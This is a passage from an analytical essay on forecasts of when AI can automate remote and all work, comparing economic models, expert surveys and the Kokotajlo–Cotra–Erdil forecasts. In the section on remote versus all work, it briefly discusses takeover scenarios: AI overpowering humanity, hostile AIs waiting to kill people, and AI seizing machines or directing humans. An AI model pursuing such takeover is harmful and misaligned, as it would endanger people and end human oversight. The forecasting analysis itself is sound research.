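In the pessimistic case, the economy roughly doubles, and increasing the number of digital workers tenfold adds almost nothing because physical work is the bottleneck. Doubling over a decade would mean growth of just over 7% a year. Barnett thought output would more likely grow at least tenfold, which over a decade would mean growth of more than 25% a year.

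Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity was the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving the labour force. Barnett inferred that remote work can often replace work in person. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which Barnett warned readers to take "with a huge grain of salt".

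The pandemic is weak evidence for this. Accountants who began working from home still did accountancy, and bricklayers still laid bricks. That shows that a lot of office work never needed an office, but it shows very little about whether a thousand times as much accountancy could make up for a shortage of bricklayers. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* similarly objects that the tasks which moved online were those best suited to it, and adds that government stimulus propped up output. Barnett accepts that many tasks may have been remote all along, but replies that AI could then take over more of the economy, so the effect would still be very large.

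Barnett also used the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, but that the true value might be about 4 because researchers seemed to publish low estimates more often. This is better evidence, but skilled work only loosely matches remote work. Surgeons are highly skilled and work with their hands, while many call-centre workers work remotely without being highly skilled.

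The pessimistic value comes from studies of how people trade off food against other goods, and it may not be pessimistic enough. The critique traces it to a paper on inflation in developing countries, whose figure seems based more on intuition than on solid estimates. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks in general, which would limit the gain to about 50% under Barnett's other assumptions.

A more basic problem is that σ may change as remote work becomes abundant. The critique illustrates this with an economy of two firms, an accountancy firm and a bricklaying firm, that each need some remote and some physical work. Customers switch easily between the firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace one kind of work with the other. At first σ for the whole economy is about 10, because customers buy more accountancy as it gets cheaper. Once most workers have moved to the accountancy firm,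 its need for physical work limits output. If physical work makes up about a quarter of that firm's inputs, output never rises much above 2.3 times its starting level, but if it makes up only 1%, output can grow about 50-fold.

So even if Barnett correctly measured a high elasticity today, that would not show that a thousandfold increase in remote work could raise output 300-fold. A doubling or tripling seems easier to defend, and would still be extraordinary. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about one number in Barnett's formula is enough to produce a range nearly that wide. The formula also leaves out new inventions. If AI that works remotely made research much faster, including research on robots, output could grow well beyond these limits.

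### From remote work to all work

In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo gave a best guess at the order of four events:

1. AI *could* do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023.
2. AI could overpower humanity.
3. AI *could* do 99% of all the tasks of 2023.
4. AI *does* 99% of those tasks.

Kokotajlo expected the first three in the same year, possibly in the same month, and the fourth some time later. (The list counts tasks, although the dialogue's question was about jobs.)

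Parts of this order follow almost from arithmetic. AI must be able to do 99% of tasks before it does them in practice. And if 34% of tasks are remote, an AI that can do 99% of all tasks must be able to do at least 97% of the remote ones, since it can fail at no more than 1% of the total. Placing the second event takes judgement. Kokotajlo argued that overpowering humanity would probably take a general-purpose agent capable of difficult, original research, and such an agent could also do nearly all remote work. But it would not need the sophisticated robots that the third event requires, or to have replaced any workers. A group of hostile AI systems might wait until they no longer needed human workers before killing people.

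Amodei also doubts that lacking a body would limit AI's power much. It could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or get people to act for it, as people already act for others they have never met. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Lee thinks this would require tens of millions of people and hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

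It is much less clear that the first three events would come within a year. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI reaches a "point of no return" within three years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance within ten years. At that point, people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander thinks reaching it probably requires superhuman AI that is already in wide use, or something more capable still. Kokotajlo's gap is shorter partly because it starts from a higher bar. It also depends on AI improving itself very quickly once it can do AI research.

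Robots are the main reason to expect a long gap between AI doing remote tasks and doing all tasks. AI might design a better robot hand in an afternoon, but someone still has to build it and test whether the elbow motor wears out after a week. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots are very simple. They seemed ready to spread widely six years before his conversation with Cotra, but still hadn't. Lee says Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of cases ten years earlier, but the last fraction of a per cent proved very hard to predict. Much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running also exists only in the heads of the people who work there. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

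Automating a physical task everywhere takes longer still, because it requires millions of robots, while one good robot design is enough to show that the task can be automated. If companies now make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and double production annually, they will reach 100 million a year in about 13 years. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and robots "all over the place". Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years AI could keep itself going without any human labour, including in mines, power plants and chip factories. Lee's median for the same milestone is 50 years.

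Even remote work will not be automated as soon as AI can do it. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were invaluable. AI might spread faster because it can do the work of the IT department that installs it, but regulation could slow it down. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil expected a delay of a few years, and perhaps a decade, even if companies could make perfect digital copies of their most productive employees.

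These are mostly educated guesses, but they suggest that forecasters should give separate dates for remote work and all work, and for when AI could do the work and when it actually does. Someone who expects AI to be able to do remote jobs by 2032 might reasonably expect people to still be cleaning hotels in 2045.

### Whether "human-level" is the right name

ParrotRobot objected to using the word "AGI" for a future in which remote work is almost free but manual work by people stays valuable. On this view, it seems odd to say that machines have reached human level if people are still doing all the cleaning, nursing and building.

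One reply is that "human-level" describes intelligence, which is why the Manifold question specifies "mentally, not physically". A mathematician who loses the use of both hands is no less intelligent. But physical work also requires intelligence. If Cotra is right that robots are limited mainly by their intelligence, not their bodies, then an AI that couldn't clean a kitchen even with an excellent robot body would lack a mental ability that most adults have, and a definition that excluded manual work would leave out that part of human intelligence.

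People who use the label can also appear to agree while meaning different things by it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes a panel at which people seemed to expect AI within five years that could do everything the best human experts can, but also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked about this, they backed off and wondered what "AGI" meant, and some said that it more or less existed already.

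ParrotRobot's objection is a good reason not to call the remote-worker milestone "human-level AI" without explanation, but the milestone is no less worth forecasting. Jobs that pay nearly half of US wages could be at risk before any robot can lay bricks. "AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs" is a clumsier name, but it makes clear that the forecast covers accountants and not bricklayers.

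## What expert surveys show when the definition changes

If the definition matters as much as the arithmetic suggests, experts should give quite different dates for different definitions. We can check this with surveys of AI researchers. Respondents to most of these surveys answered before ChatGPT's release or within a year after it, so their dates are poor guides to what will happen, but they still show how much an answer depends on the question. The best evidence comes from surveys in which the same people answered questions about several definitions, or randomly chosen groups answered questions about different ones, because then little except the wording differs.

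### Half, 90% and 99% of tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues varied the threshold directly. In the summer of 2018 they approached random attendees at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses, 119 from two mainstream conferences and 45 from a conference on human-level AI. Respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do a given share of all paid tasks at least as well as a typical human. These were the median answers, in years from 2018:

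| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents gave a 50% chance that narrow systems working collectively could do half of tasks by about 2028, 90% by about 2043 and 99% by about 2068. They expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Requiring a single broad system delayed the forecast for 90% of tasks by seven and a half years but didn't change the forecast for 99%, perhaps because respondents thought that anyone able to automate nearly every unusual task would have a general system by then.

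The median forecasts imply that AI takes over the remaining work only slightly more slowly after it reaches 90% of tasks, even though the next nine percentage points take 25 years. The share of tasks left to people falls from 50% to 10% in 15 years, halving about every six and a half years, and then from 10% to 1% in 25 years, halving about every seven and a half. Subtracting one median from another is rough, but the typical respondent seems to have expected AI to get through the hard tasks at a fairly steady pace, without getting stuck at 90%.

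The 25-year gap is less certain than it looks. The questions came in ascending order, so someone who had just written "25 years" for 90% would naturally write a larger number for 99%, whatever they might have answered if asked only about 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also seem to have calculated the medians without the 15 respondents who thought AI would never do 99% of tasks. Including them would make the 99% date somewhat later.

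The same people estimated what share of tasks AI could do in 2018. The median answer was 21.5%, and they expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. But individual answers ranged across the whole scale, even for 2018. The 2018 estimate required no prediction, so the disagreement about it must have come from differing knowledge of AI or from different ideas of what counts as a task and as being able to do it.

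The forecasts also depended on who was surveyed. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the published version of the survey, reports that attendees of the different conferences had similar expectations for the following decade but not for the more extreme milestones. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave a median of 15 years for 90% of tasks, compared with 25 for the whole sample. After adjusting for job, region and gender, their dates for the 90% and 99% thresholds were roughly half as far away as other respondents'. Surveying a different conference therefore changed the forecast about as much as moving between the 90% and 99% thresholds.

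### 90% of tasks against every task

In reporting their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues pointed out that a less demanding definition should give an earlier date, other things being equal. They had based their definition on one from a 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and got a median answer of 2040. Grace and colleagues asked about *every* task, done better and more cheaply, and got 2061. Toby Walsh used an almost identical definition in 2017 and got 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. This fits the expected pattern, although over 40% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from groups interested in general AI, who tended to give earlier dates regardless of the definition.

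In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, two years later than the 2058 they calculated from the 2016 answers about every task, even though 90% is a lower bar.

The threshold may still make a difference, because other changes between the surveys could have hidden its effect. The surveys were three years apart, and each group's date was about 41 or 42 years away when it answered. The 2019 respondents were different people, who had published at later meetings of the same two conferences. Only the 2016 definition required machines to be cheaper than people. The 2016 respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should have made their dates earlier.

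The choice of statistical method changes the forecast by more than the difference between the surveys. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The same 2016 answers give 2058 by the first method and 2061 by the second.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. These people saw the original "every task" definition both times. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

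In 2019, one group gave 2076 for every task and another gave 2060 for over 90% of tasks. Some of this 16-year gap probably comes from differences between the groups, since the 49 people in the first had already given a date four years later than the full sample's in 2016. The remaining 12 years or so are plausible for the step from 90% to 100% of tasks, but could easily be due to chance. Giving each definition to a random half of the new respondents would have been a much better test of the definition's effect.

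### Asking for a year or for a chance

Zhang and colleagues and Grace and colleagues asked their questions about dates in two forms. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve in either form.

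The two forms of the question give very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey in which the forecasts of respondents who gave years reached a 50% chance of AI doing every task after 17 years. The forecasts of respondents who gave chances reached 50% after 34 years. At 20 years, the first group's forecast implies a chance above 50%, while the second group's was well below it.

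The same effect appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues say that asking for years made forecasts 57% shorter, but their regression uses logarithms, so the result implies about 43%. Nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. Their published date therefore combines answers from two groups that disagreed by a factor of two about the same definition.

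This makes it risky to compare surveys that used different forms of the question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for years, the form that tends to give earlier dates. Their estimate of 25 years for 90% of tasks might have been much longer if they had asked for chances, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap between it and Zhang and colleagues' 41 years to the definition or the respondents.

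### Every task and every occupation

The largest effect of wording appears in the answers to two similar questions. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

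| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 survey was the largest, with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap between the two sets of answers can't come from asking different kinds of people.

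These answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or at least be close. The gap appears in near-term forecasts as well as distant ones. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037, or 4 and 14 years away. The dates for a 50% chance were 24 and 93 years away. In both cases, the forecast wait was 3.5 to 4 times as long for occupations as for tasks.

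A real difference between tasks and occupations probably doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts. Respondents may have counted the work of fitting tasks together as part of an occupation but not as a task. But managers are paid to plan and coordinate, so these are tasks too. An AI that could do every manager's tasks better than the manager would be unlikely to need another seven decades to learn how a bookkeeper's tasks fit together.

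A few hard-to-automate occupations can't fully explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations, because it also appears for a single, ordinary occupation. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America expected machines to do every task in 74 years, but to be able to replace AI researchers only in about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Hard-to-automate occupations may still have influenced the forecasts for all occupations, since respondents first had to name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated.

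Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper on the 2023 survey, suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated give little support to this. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Healthcare practitioners often work with their hands, but management and the arts came next. In 2016, respondents from every region also expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and surgeons long before AI researchers.

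People may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers replacing everyone, which is an easy mistake when the question mentions surgeons and shop assistants. This would add years to their forecasts for regulation and retraining. It doesn't explain the late dates for automating AI researchers' work very well, though, because AI laboratories would presumably be among the first employers to use an AI that could do their research.

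Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. This difference seems unlikely to be the main reason for the 69-year gap, because respondents would have had to expect wars or other disasters to hold back AI for most of a century.

The order of the questions seems the most likely explanation for the gap, although the surveys can't confirm it. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be automated late. By the time they were asked about "all occupations", they had spent several minutes thinking about particular jobs and what makes them hard. The other group was asked only about "every task", and nobody can consider thousands of tasks one by one. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They could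 test this explanation by asking a random group about the same occupations before asking about every task.

If the order of the questions explains the difference, it is still unclear which date is better. Thinking about particular jobs could remind people how much there is to automate, or it could make them dwell on the hardest cases. In a third method, Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the answer about tasks.

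A headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 gives only half of the result, because similar researchers in the same survey gave 2116 for very nearly the same event. That 69-year gap is far larger than the 25 years between the 90% and 99% forecasts in the 2018 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

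### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition when it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how well people did the work in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

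This definition is easier to meet in some ways than the "every task" definition of 2023, because physical work doesn't count and AI no longer has to be cheaper than people. The cost limit covers only inference, the computing needed to run the system. It excludes the cost of setting the system up for each employer and paying someone to check its work. But the human standard is much higher than the median worker that Zhang and colleagues used.

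The panel's 90% threshold is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to each occupation separately rather than to all tasks pooled, as in 2019. Suppose there are 300 non-physical occupations with 20 tasks each. An AI that failed at a random 5% of all these tasks would miss the 90% mark in about 23 occupations. Even an AI that failed at only 1% would have about a one-in-four chance of missing it in at least one occupation. The panel's threshold is therefore closer to requiring 99% of all non-physical tasks than to requiring 90% of them.

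The Institute also summarizes the definition in a footnote, as AI that outperforms "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a different test. Matching the best people is harder than beating the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations. The longer wording is therefore the better one to quote with the forecasts.

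Panelists predicted when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which may differ from when it will exist. Their answers therefore depend on their beliefs about the other panelists as well as about AI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks the others will need five years to accept it, should answer 2045. A panelist who expects an impressive demonstration to convince the others too early should answer with an earlier date than their own.

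Probably not everyone answered this way. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the forum user titotal argues that respondents probably misread an earlier question that also depended on what the panel would say. That question was long and complicated, and there was no reminder of what people were predicting. The Institute's team corrected its document's description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings. titotal recommends asking people directly what they expect from AI and adding separate questions that can be scored. That would help here too, since the answers don't show how many panelists just gave their own date for AGI.

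The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%), so it passes 50% about halfway between those years, around 2057. The Institute gives no such range for the superforecasters, but by the same reasoning their overall 50% date must be later than 2047.

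The 2057 figure is only approximate. It assumes that the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A more serious problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, which may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 30% | 30% |
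| Second | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' individual overall probabilities is 30%. To find the real overall median, the Institute would have to combine each panelist's answers before taking the median.

Still, 2057 is a better figure than 2050 to compare with the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023, because 2047 was an overall 50% date. The 2026 panel's date is about ten years later, even though AI had improved for more than two years and the new definition leaves out all physical work. The stricter human comparison and the need to pass in every occupation probably explain part of this. The panel also has a different mix of people, and only the 2023 respondents were told to assume that science would go on undisturbed. The surveys don't show how much each of these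 contributed, so the later date is not evidence that experts have become more sceptical.

In fact, both experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would have a larger impact on society by 2040 when the Institute asked in 2026 than when it asked in 2025. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, though their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but many panelists apparently think AI could transform society without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

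The median expert also expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028. So the experts expected at least 20 years to pass between AI doing a day's work in one field and AI outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

The forecasts for software may already be too cautious. The median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But software is unusually easy to test automatically, so faster progress there does not necessarily mean that the panel's date for every other occupation is as far off.

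## Forecasts of when computer-based work becomes automatable

In November 2023, three researchers forecast in *AI Timelines* when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years (about 2027), meaning that it was as likely to take less time as more. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40 (about 2063). Since they used the same definition and answered at the same time, nearly all of this tenfold spread must come from different beliefs about AI.

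### What the three disagreed about

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when developers will have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was lower by a few factors of ten, partly because they disagreed about slow feedback. An AI that predicts the next moment of a video gets feedback immediately, but someone running a company may wait months for it. If AI had to learn mainly from long tasks, training would take far more computation. Kokotajlo guessed that 100 trillion short examples plus 100 million tasks of a million seconds each (about 12 days) would be enough. If a short example lasts one second, adding the long tasks only doubles the total length of the training material, whereas making every short example that long would multiply it by a million.

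By 2023 Cotra agreed with much of this, but still thought it plausible that AI would need 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4 to do the job of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Developers could increase training computation quickly for three or four years by spending more, up to tens of billions of dollars on a training run. After that, they would need new chip factories, and progress would slow. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the definition before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Expecting AI to miss the fast period leads to a later median, because the remaining progress would be slower. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, thought that disagreements like this one probably explained some of the nine-year gap between the two medians, but not most of it.

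They also disagreed about how much to allow for practical obstacles. In 2020, Cotra had expected the AI products of 2023 to arrive in about 2021. Kokotajlo admitted to a similar mistake, but thought the right correction was to add about three years to a forecast. Cotra and Erdil preferred to multiply the forecast wait, so that longer forecasts get longer delays. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend, such as a graph of computer speeds. He did multiply for scenarios built from steps. Arrival in 2025 seemed easy to imagine, so he doubled the wait from two years to four.

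Cotra and Erdil both worried that AI could not learn unfamiliar work as people do, and they discussed a way to test this. Developers would train an AI to pick up new platform and adventure games, then give it a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen. If it played decently after an hour, Erdil would move substantially towards Cotra's dates, and Cotra towards Kokotajlo's. Neither expected an AI to pass within a few years. Kokotajlo didn't think the result mattered much, because an AI trained specifically for AI research could speed up that research even if it could not learn anything else quickly.

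Erdil's forecast was longer mostly because Erdil distrusted the computation-based approach, giving the model a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. Erdil said that anyone certain of the model should roughly agree with Cotra. But half of Cotra's 50% chance by year 13 is 25%, so the median has to be later unless AI would also arrive quickly if the model is wrong. If the model was wrong, Erdil saw no other clear route to human-level AI, and gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 and not 3 or 300. Erdil replied that the date was hard to justify and mostly reflected the odds at which Erdil would bet. This makes the 40-year forecast harder to dispute or learn from than the other two.

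Near the end, Kokotajlo described a fast scenario and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each stage.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: developers train it as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a still bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
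| Late 2025: millions of people treat it as a colleague, and it keeps learning new tasks | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: it does nearly all the AI research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra. Erdil had imagined an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI laboratory, and would have moved much less, perhaps not at all, for one that could do only the research. So forecasters who agree on what they are forecasting can still misunderstand each other about the steps towards it.

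### Where they stood by late 2026

| Date | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027, for 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036, same question | 2063, same question |
| Early 2025 | 2027, for AGI | Early 2030s, implied | About 2055, for all remotable jobs |
| November 2026 | 2027, for superintelligence | — | 2040, for full automation |

Before the dialogue, Cotra's 2020 report had centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra's own date was 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In a comment on the dialogue in about early 2025, Cotra gave no new year but agreed closely with another commenter, whose answer was the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 answers. That is about 7 years (the square root of 4 × 13), which points to the early 2030s. Cotra added that the date would have matched Kokotajlo's if useful personal assistants had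 also arrived on schedule.

Erdil's expectations for 2023 to 2033 turned out to be too low. Erdil expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, but it took less than two. Erdil also expected AI companies to be earning around $30 billion a year each in ten years, which a commenter on the dialogue calculated would take about three. In early 2025 Erdil shortened the expected wait only from 40 years to 30, because AI's ability to stay on track through long projects was still improving at about the expected rate. The new forecast was for the *complete* automation of *remotable* jobs, which is a stricter standard than automating 99% of the jobs that are already remote.

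Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo again in November 2026. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, but doesn't define the term. If it includes physical work such as bricklaying, Erdil presumably expects remote jobs to be automatable sooner. If it means that employers have replaced their workers, AI could be able to do the work earlier still. Erdil's forecast has therefore moved at least 23 years earlier if full automation covers all remote work, and possibly much more.

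Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are now 13 calendar years apart, down from 36. The ratio between their expected waits is about the same as before, having gone from 4 years against 40 to roughly one year against 13 or 14. The comparison is loose because superintelligence and full automation are different events.

The main disagreement has also shifted to whether AI can speed up AI research enough, with a roughly fixed supply of chips, to make ten years of progress in perhaps six months. Erdil puts the chance of this leading to AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agree that this difference isn't huge, even though their median forecasts are many years apart. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. That is close to the old test of learning, although beating every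 game after long training would be less impressive than picking up an unfamiliar one in an hour.

### Replacing one threshold with stages

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts don't use a 99% threshold. They give dates for a series of milestones instead:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
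- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two milestones could arrive while AI is still bad at bookkeeping. Only TED-AI resembles the remote-worker definition, though it sets a higher human standard. Forecasting the milestones separately also reveals disagreements that a single date would hide. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder a little sooner than Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, did, but TED-AI a little later.

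In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had been extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon, which they now thought was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, after a new model impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

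By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were questioning whether any time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to extend the trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds only four months. The result depends much more on the current uplift and its growth, and those estimates rely heavily on AI company employees' reports of their own productivity.

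Forecasts changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

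They also estimate a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which they describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had noticed that Kokotajlo's estimate for the same period was 23% after the August update.

This is a large change to base mainly on one report. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. However, simpler calculations by Lifland and colleagues, some of which don't use METR's estimate, put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecasts also assume that nobody, including governments and companies, deliberately slows AI development by much.

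### Ability, use and superhuman performance

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The earlier dates mostly assume that AI keeps getting better at long tasks at the present rate. The later dates allow for a shortage of computing power from about 2028, or for AI never becoming able to remember and learn on the job as people do.

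Alexander's median forecast is a further four years until AI is clearly better than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years until it is doing half of knowledge-work jobs. On these numbers, superhuman AI probably arrives while most knowledge workers still have jobs. If so, anyone relying on employment figures to detect human-level AI would notice it only after AI had become superhuman.

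Adding the medians suggests that AI will be doing half of knowledge work in 2044. But in Alexander's most likely scenario, AI reaches the 90% threshold in 2031 and does more than half the jobs by the late 2030s. Both can be right because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, and medians of separate waits don't generally add up to the median of the total. People who quote "Alexander's AGI date" could fairly give either 2031, the most likely year, or 2034, the median.

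In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Alexander's ten-year wait is compatible with that, at least until AI can manage its own introduction into workplaces. A forecaster can therefore expect very capable AI soon without expecting mass unemployment in the same year.

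### Three reasons why published dates differ

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts 15 sets of forecasts on one chart. Thirteen come from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil and Lifland, and the other two come from FutureSearch and the forecasting site Metaculus. Each forecaster had made at least two dated forecasts with some indication of uncertainty. FutureSearch admits that its shared definition, which covers only cognitive labour, fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

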